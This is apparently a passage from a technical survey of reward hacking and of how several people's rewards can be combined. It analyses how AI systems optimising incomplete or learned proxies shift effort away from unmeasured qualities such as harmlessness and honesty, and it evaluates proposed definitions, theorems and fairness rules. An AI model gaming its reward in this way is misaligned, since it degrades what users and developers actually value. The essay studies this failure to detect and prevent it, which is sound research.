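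A proxy point sets a ceiling on a score, whereas a floor protects the quality the score is meant to measure. To find the proxy points, the developer needs a trustworthy evaluation, at least for long enough to see where the learned score and the real quality diverge. The points may also depend on one another. A long answer can be useful if every paragraph is relevant and tedious if half of them aren't, so the right ceiling for length depends on relevance. Finding each proxy point separately could therefore give the wrong ceilings when the scores are combined.

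### Learning several references from one set of comparisons

Dai and colleagues collected separate labels for each quality. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study how much a developer can learn without such labels. An expert compares two trajectories and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The method infers a vector of rewards from these answers.

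In their model, the references affect the expert's answers in only two ways. The probability of preferring one trajectory depends on the total difference across the references, and the probability of calling the pair incomparable grows with how unevenly that difference is spread, measured by its standard deviation.

Suppose the references are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. One response beats another by 3 on helpfulness and ties on the other two, for a difference of (3, 0, 0). A difference of (−1, 2, 2) has the same total and the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers from the expert. A method that fits the comparisons perfectly could therefore learn either difference.

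Drago and colleagues work out what this ambiguity does to a weighted sum. If the developer puts weights w on the learned rewards, training maximises the true rewards with the weights

w̃ = e + c · U(w − e),

where e is the vector of equal weights. U is an unknown rotation or reflection that leaves e unchanged, and c is an unknown number, at most 1 when the developer sets the model's sensitivity to conflict high enough. Equal weights are therefore always safe, because w − e is then zero. Weights near equality also give Pareto-optimal policies, since a small rotated difference can't make any true weight negative. If all but one of the references have the same weight, the remaining one can have anything up to twice its equal share. This limit is two thirds of the total for three references but only a fifth for ten.

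Extreme weights are riskier. If the developer puts all the weight on the learned helpfulness reward, and the method has confused (3, 0, 0) with (−1, 2, 2), the true weights are (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), so training penalizes real helpfulness. Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for three references. No other policy can beat the resulting policy on all three by more than a quarter of the largest range of any reference.

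With two references, every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned rewards is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones. However, the comparisons don't show which learned reward is helpfulness, so weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness could be applied the wrong way round. The resulting policy would still be on the Pareto front but would favour harmlessness over helpfulness. A few comparisons labelled as judging helpfulness or harmlessness would presumably resolve this.

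These guarantees assume that the learned rewards reproduce the expert's answers exactly, and they rely on the model's measure of conflict, which ignores signs. A careful expert would call (3, 0, 0) an improvement and (−1, 2, 2) incomparable, and a model that used this difference could learn more from the same answers. Another reason to distrust extreme weights doesn't depend on this model. If three learned scores have independent errors of the same size, an equal-weight average has an error only about 58% as large, while an extreme weighting depends entirely on one score.

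### References that nobody included

A learned score can be accurate and still leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. Higher values of any attribute give the person more utility but take more of a limited resource to maintain, and each attribute has a minimum value.

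Their first theorem states that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily bad, since the minimum might be acceptable.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality and 7 for each of the others, and is trained on a proxy that rewards only revenue and engagement quality. The total of the four attributes can rise from 16 to 20 as they all approach 5. Further optimisation keeps raising the proxy, but the total falls to 14.1 as the two rewarded attributes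 reach about 7.07 and the others drop to zero.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to cause severe damage.

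The first condition rules out constant exchange rates. Suppose revenue and well-being can add up to at most zero. If utility is their sum, trading well-being for an equal amount of revenue never lowers it. But if utility is 2 − 2^(−revenue) − 2^(−well-being), each further unit of well-being lost lowers utility by more than the last. Moving from (0, 0) to (3, −3) lowers utility from 0 to about −6, and moving to (10, −10) lowers it to about −1,022.

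The recommendation example doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because resource use depends on the square of each attribute. Pushing an attribute further below zero therefore uses more of the resource, which limits the loss. The loss is also limited when the true reward is a weighted sum of expected returns in a finite environment, because discounted returns there are bounded. In both cases, omitting a reference can still lose all the value that the reference provided.

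Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, raising a suitable proxy also raises true utility. Alternatively, the person can regularly replace the proxy, each time including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if the state changes little between replacements and the optimiser wastes no resources. The person must also know which attributes matter, even though they can't write them all into the proxy. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates with new human feedback resemble the second remedy, but they don't add a reference that crowdworkers aren't asked about.

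### Effort that moves to what the evaluation measures

The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied a similar problem in employment contracts. They showed in 1991 that people who do several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems and conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable under any finite evaluation. They derive this from axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny.

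Four of the axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are dimensions, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited. These four don't imply the conclusion. If the evaluator reports a single number, the correctly weighted sum of all the dimensions, the axiom about evaluation holds, but an agent that maximises this number does exactly what the designer wants.

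In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang argue that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. However, if the score is the correctly weighted sum, movement in the other directions doesn't change the value to the designer. Their proof needs the further assumption that the reward gives no weight to some of the qualities. This is often realistic, but whether it holds depends on the particular evaluator, so finiteness alone doesn't establish it.

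With that assumption, the agent acts as if a measured quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true weight, r is the weight the reward gives it, and λ is the extent to which the reward drives the agent's behaviour. The table gives an example with λ = 0.5 and three units of effort, where each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

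| Quality | True weight | Reward's weight | Best effort | Actual effort | Agent's weight ÷ true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.43 | 2.5 |
| Brevity | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | not measured | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The true value falls from 3 to about 2.56, and harmlessness loses the most effort, as Wang and Huang's main theorem predicts. Total effort is fixed, so extra effort on helpfulness has to come from elsewhere. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss would be smaller if effort on helpfulness also improved harmlessness.

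They call the last column the *distortion index* and propose that developers calculate it before deployment. They say the agent puts too much effort into any measured quality whose index is above 1. But brevity has an index of 1.1 and receives less than half the effort it should, because the reward for helpfulness is much stronger. In this example, overinvestment starts at an index of about 1.6. A value above 1 therefore doesn't prove overinvestment, though the index can still show which qualities the reward favours relative to the others.

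A fifth axiom concerns agents with tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit as the number of tools grows.

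The axiom implies the falling coverage but not the growing severity. Their proof assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls, which their main theorem doesn't establish. Suppose all qualities have a true weight of 1, every measured one has a reward weight of 4, and the rest of the example is unchanged. The agent then loses 17% of the achievable value when the evaluation covers half the qualities and 24% when it covers a tenth, but only 7% when it covers a hundredth. With so few measured qualities to divert effort towards, the agent divides most of its effort in the right proportions. The model therefore doesn't prove that agents find more ways to cheat when they have more tools, though real agents may well do so.

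### What each definition can detect

If a developer applies the three definitions to learned scores, the move from B to E does not count as reward hacking under any of them. The learned helpfulness score rises from 7 to 9 and the harmlessness score stays at 7, so the sum is higher, E dominates B and neither score has fallen. If an independent measurement put E's real helpfulness at 6, the move would count as reward hacking under all three definitions.

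Such a measurement can also show that a proxy was hackable all along. Suppose a model learns Bob's rewards correctly as [0, 1, 3] but learns Ann's as [3, 1.5, 0] instead of [3, 1, 0]. The sum of the learned rewards, [3, 2.5, 3], is unhackable relative to the learned rewards under the dominance definition. It is hackable relative to the true rewards, because an unhackable proxy must value the bedroom at a third of the attic and kitchen together, which is 2 rather than 2.5.

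Missing references affect the definitions differently. Suppose training raises helpfulness and harmlessness from 7 to 8 each, while honesty, which nobody measured, falls from 7 to 3. None of the three definitions classifies this change as reward hacking. The table shows how each classifies it once the developer adds honesty to the list of references.

| Definition | Verdict with honesty included |
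|---|---|
| Combined-reference | hacking if honesty has more than 20% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally |
| Dominance | not hacking, because two references rose |
| No-loss | hacking, because honesty fell |

A longer list of references makes the no-loss definition stricter and the dominance definition more lenient. If the listed references are accurate, adding more therefore cannot overturn a finding of hacking under the no-loss definition, or a finding of no hacking under the dominance definition when some reference rose. Other verdicts under these two definitions can change. For example, a move from B to D looks dominated until the developer discovers that it also made the chatbot more honest. A combined-reference verdict can change in either direction.

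New human judgements can reveal errors in a learned score, but they are less useful for finding a missing reference, because people usually answer only the questions they are asked. The instructions for Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers described 14 categories of harm, so the workers could recognise harmful responses that the cost model had missed. If the instructions had left out a fifteenth category, it could have been missing from the training data, the human evaluation and the verdicts of all three definitions.

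## Setting the exchange rates when the references belong to different people

A developer who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness can find an exchange rate by asking which trades they would accept. This doesn't work for Ann and Bob. Ann's choices show how much she values the attic relative to the bedroom, and Bob's show how much he values the kitchen relative to the bedroom, but nobody's choices show how a point for Ann compares with a point for Bob. Ann's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale or origin of her rewards, because her ranking of policies stays the same if every return is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

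### How rescaling changes the verdicts

Take the robot with the weak battery again, with rewards of [3, 1, 0] for Ann and [0, 1, 3] for Bob. Suppose it used to clean the bedroom and kitchen every day, but after training on a proxy it cleans the attic instead half the time. The proxy return rises, Ann's return rises from 1 to 2, and Bob's falls from 4 to 2.

| Standard | Ann's original scale | Ann's rewards times ten |
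|---|---|---|
| Combined reference: equal-weight sum | 5 to 4, hacking | 14 to 22, not hacking |
| Combined reference: worst-off person's return | 1 to 2, not hacking | 4 to 2, hacking |
| Dominance | not hacking, because Ann gains | not hacking |
| No-loss | hacking, because Bob loses | hacking |

The results of the sum and the worst-off rule both reverse, in opposite directions. Changing the origin affects only the worst-off rule. If Ann adds 3 to her return for every policy, the sum still falls by 1, but the lowest return falls from 4 to 2 instead of rising. Neither change affects the dominance and no-loss definitions, because they compare Ann's returns only with each other. But any rule for choosing among the undominated policies still has to account for the scales somehow.

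### Adding up rescaled returns

The simplest fix is to rescale each person's returns so that their worst available policy gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add the rescaled returns. This makes Ann's choice of scale and origin irrelevant, but it assumes that moving from one's worst policy to one's best matters equally to everyone. If dust in the attic gives Ann asthma and Bob just likes a tidy kitchen, both their returns still run from 0 to 1. Someone who doesn't care at all has no range to rescale and drops out of the sum, while someone with the faintest preference has as much influence as Ann.

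The exchange rate also depends on what the robot can do. With a full battery, Ann's and Bob's returns both run from 0 to 4, so their points count equally. With the weak battery, Ann's best return is 3 and Bob's is 4, so a point for Ann counts a third more than a point for Bob, even though neither person's preferences have changed. A change in the robot's abilities alone can therefore make a safe proxy hackable. For example, the equal-weight sum [3, 2, 3] scores a clean kitchen at 3 and a 99% chance of a clean attic at 2.97, but the rescaled sum for the weak battery scores them at 0.75 and 0.99, which reverses their ranking.

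### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing utilities by borrowing from voting theory, where only each voter's ranking matters. In an ordinary election, a candidate's rank depends on how many other candidates the voter likes less. Counting doesn't work for stochastic policies, because there are infinitely many, but their occupancy measures form a solid whose volume can be measured. A policy's rank for Ann is the share of that volume made up of policies she likes no better, or equivalently, the probability that she would like a policy drawn uniformly from the solid no better.

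Suppose the robot cleans exactly one room a day. The solid is then a triangle with a corner for each room. The share of the triangle that gives Ann a return of at most v is v²/3 for v between 0 and 1, and 1 − (3 − v)²/6 for v between 1 and 3. Always cleaning the bedroom gives her 1, so its rank is about 33%. A coin toss between the attic and the kitchen gives her 1.5, so its rank is 62.5%. Bob's ranks for these two policies are the same as Ann's.

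One of their rules, *quantile fairness*, maximises the lowest rank that anyone gives the policy. Here it selects the coin toss, even if Ann multiplies her rewards by ten. After that change, the ordinary worst-off rule would select a policy that cleans the attic only one day in eleven, and the equal-weight sum would select one that cleans it every day.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The one at the solid's centre of mass does. For each person, the policies with the same return as this one lie on a flat sheet through that point, and Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because each person might want a different action.

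The central policy does not depend on what anyone wants, so their algorithm searches for a better one. It guesses a rank, converts it into a floor on each person's return, checks whether any policy meets all the floors, and then raises or lowers the guess. They also adapt the *proportional veto core*, in which each of n people in turn strikes out the 1/n of the volume that they like least. Up to a small tolerance, no group of 60% of the people can then agree that more than 40% of all policies are better than the chosen one.

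Other voting rules can also be used, though some are hard to compute. Borda count adds up the ranks that people give a policy, and approval voting counts the people who rank it above some threshold. Finding the approval winner is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8. Borda count is a nonlinear function of the returns, so Skalse and Abate's theorem generally rules out training on it with a scalar Markovian reward.

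To make the result Pareto optimal, Alamdari and colleagues choose the policy with the highest total return among those that meet the floors. No other policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would also meet the floors and would have a higher total. This proof works with any positive weights, but the weights can affect which policy is chosen. Suppose the rule requires only a rank of one third, so that Ann and Bob each need a return of at least 1. Any split between the attic and the kitchen that gives each room at least a third of the days meets the floors, and at equal weights all these splits tie. If Ann's rewards are ten times larger, the robot cleans the attic two days in three. Rescaling the returns first prevents this but brings back the assumption about equal ranges.

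Volume is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer lists two ways of cleaning the kitchen as separate actions, a random policy cleans the kitchen more often. Bob then looks harder to satisfy, and quantile fairness lowers the probability of cleaning the attic from 0.5 to about 0.36. Rescaled returns don't have this problem.

The experiments don't settle which approach is better. Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who monitors five warehouses on behalf of people who care about different ones. With five people, the Gini index of inequality (0 means complete equality) was 0.019 for quantile fairness, 0.286 for the worst-off rule and 0.439 for the sum. But they applied the worst-off rule and the sum to rewards with randomly drawn scales, then calculated the index from returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore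 shows that mismatched scales do harm, but it doesn't compare quantile fairness with adding up rescaled returns.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

Fixed weights have another problem when people disagree about the facts, as when Ann put the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob put it at 0.1. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can then rule out a plan that both people prefer to an even compromise. The paper's example is a cake whose colour two people predict differently, but its numbers, divided by ten, also fit the cleaning robot. Each day the robot can clean the attic (3 for Ann, 0 for Bob), clean the kitchen (0 for Ann, 3 for Bob) or give both rooms a quick clean (2 for each).

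As before, Ann and Bob each expect 2.7 if the robot cleans the attic on wet days and the kitchen on dry days, so both prefer this weather plan to the quick clean. But no fixed weights would make the robot choose it. With a weight of r on Ann and 1 − r on Bob, the attic scores 3r, the quick clean 2 and the kitchen 3(1 − r). The quick clean scores highest if r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the robot cleans only the room that one person prefers, whatever the weather. At exactly 2/3, the attic ties with the quick clean, but Bob can expect at most 2 from any choice between them.

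Under Critch's theorem, the robot must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If both weights start at 0.5, observing rain changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ann and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one.

| Weather | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Attic | Quick clean | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.3 |
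| Dry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.7 |

The reason is that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what Ann expects by her own beliefs and what Bob expects by his. A single agent would face the same problem if it thought that a hidden coin had been tossed. On heads, Ann's beliefs are true and only her reward counts; on tails, the same goes for Bob. As evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates the odds on the coin, and those odds are the weights. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, no evidence changes the odds, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that the theorem also holds for more than two people.

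The changes accumulate. If Ann and Bob each repeat their forecasts every day, each wet day multiplies the odds in Ann's favour by nine. After two wet days the odds are 81 to one, and a dry third day only reduces them to nine to one, so the robot still cleans the attic.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a small grid world. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves failed. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Eight successes in a row cut the second person's relative weight to about 17% of its starting value (0.8⁸), and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Because the first person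 believed that moves never failed, their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

### Whether the shift counts as hacking

The weather plan looks like reward hacking to someone who judges the robot by its initial equal weights. Under those weights the total is 3 instead of 4, while the proxy, which follows the forecasts, has gone up.

The dominance definition doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the chance of rain is really 0.5. The weather plan then gives Ann and Bob 1.5 each on average, so the quick clean dominates it. A developer who knows the real chance would call the switch from the quick clean to the weather plan hacking under all three definitions. But the weather plan dominates the quick clean by Ann's and Bob's forecasts, so the switch isn't hacking under any of the definitions if those forecasts are used. The definitions compare expected returns but don't specify whose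 expectations to use.

Critch would reply that Ann and Bob placed a bet and the robot is settling it. The theorem assumes that they already know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Refusing the bet would leave both worse off by their own estimates, and they might buy separate robots instead. Pitis (2023) objects in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the bargain is socially suboptimal if the robot has better information than the people it serves, and recommends trying to reconcile their beliefs. That seems right when a reliable forecast exists, since Ann and Bob would presumably want to see it before betting, but the bet is hard to fault when there is no such forecast.

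An auditor can also tell whether the robot's behaviour changed because a bet was settled or because the robot malfunctioned. The starting weights, the forecasts and the weather record together determine the weights on any day. If the robot cleans the attic when those weights favour the kitchen, it has malfunctioned.

Bob may still feel cheated after a week of rain. In the grid world, Desai and colleagues found that the losing person's own estimate of their future reward fell sharply once the agent turned away, and they acknowledge that this person may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell also expect the benefits only if people keep to the contract after it settles their bets.

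### Different discount rates

Fixed weights also fail when people agree about probabilities but not about how much the future matters. In Pitis's example, an agent either plays or works each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives belong to one procrastinator, but they could also belong to two people who share a robot.

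| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the agent plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this in general. Besides Harsanyi's three premises, the theorem assumes that everyone has some influence and that the people's and the aggregate's rankings of tomorrow's plans stay the same overnight. Suppose one person is indifferent between two policies and the other is not. Only the second person's preference then affects the aggregate's ranking, so the aggregate must discount the future as that person does. Swapping the two people shows that it must also discount as the first person does, which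 is impossible if their discount factors differ.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work. The reward for playing thus depends on what happened before, and the agent has to keep track of one extra number per objective. (If the discount factors are constant, as here, a clock is enough.)

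An agent that applied the initial weights afresh every day would never work, which answers the objection that, by those weights, the agent is passing up 3.20 for 3.00 on the second day. A harder objection is that the first day's preferences now govern all later days. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work. Pitis agrees that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever, and suggests blending the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In an example where preferences change over the first ten steps, a blend with 90% inherited weight achieved 3.105 of the 3.200 available by the first day's standard, and the agent still eventually adopted the new preferences.

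### Misreported rewards and beliefs

All these methods rely on people to report what they want, and people may gain by lying. Ann can increase her influence over a sum or the worst-off rule by misstating the scale of her rewards. This doesn't work under ranking by volume, but she can still lie about how the rooms compare.

Suppose the robot cleans one room a day under quantile fairness, and Ann reports [3, 1.9, 0] instead of her true rewards, [3, 1, 0]. Random policies now appear to give her higher returns, so any given return has a lower rank for her. To compensate, the robot raises the probability of cleaning the attic from 0.5 to about 0.57. Her true return rises from 1.5 to 1.71, and Bob's falls to 1.29. But if she claims to like the bedroom as much as the attic, the robot stops cleaning the attic, and her true return falls to about 0.77. She needs to know roughly what Bob wants to choose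 a lie that helps her.

For ordinary elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for policies. But they argue that manipulation would be difficult if the robot learned people's rewards by watching their behaviour (*inverse reinforcement learning*) instead of asking. To pass off 1.9 as her value for the bedroom, Ann would have to choose a clean bedroom over an even chance of a clean attic whenever the robot was watching, losing half a point on average each time. This discourages lying but doesn't rule it out, because a few staged choices could influence the robot for years.

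People can also lie about their beliefs. In the weather example, suppose Ann believes the chance of rain is 0.9 but reports 0.5. On wet days she still outweighs Bob by five to one, and the robot cleans the attic. On dry days her share of the weight is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, which is enough to make the robot do the quick clean instead of cleaning the kitchen. Her expected return rises from 2.7 to 2.9 by her real forecast, while Bob's falls from 2.7 to 1.8 by his.

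Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and adds that people may also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal in order to get a larger starting weight. Bob has some protection, because the theorem assumes both people know the policy before they agree to it. He can see that this policy gives him less than the 2 he would get from a quick clean every day, and can demand a larger starting weight. But he can't tell from the policy whether Ann is lying or is really unsure about the rain.
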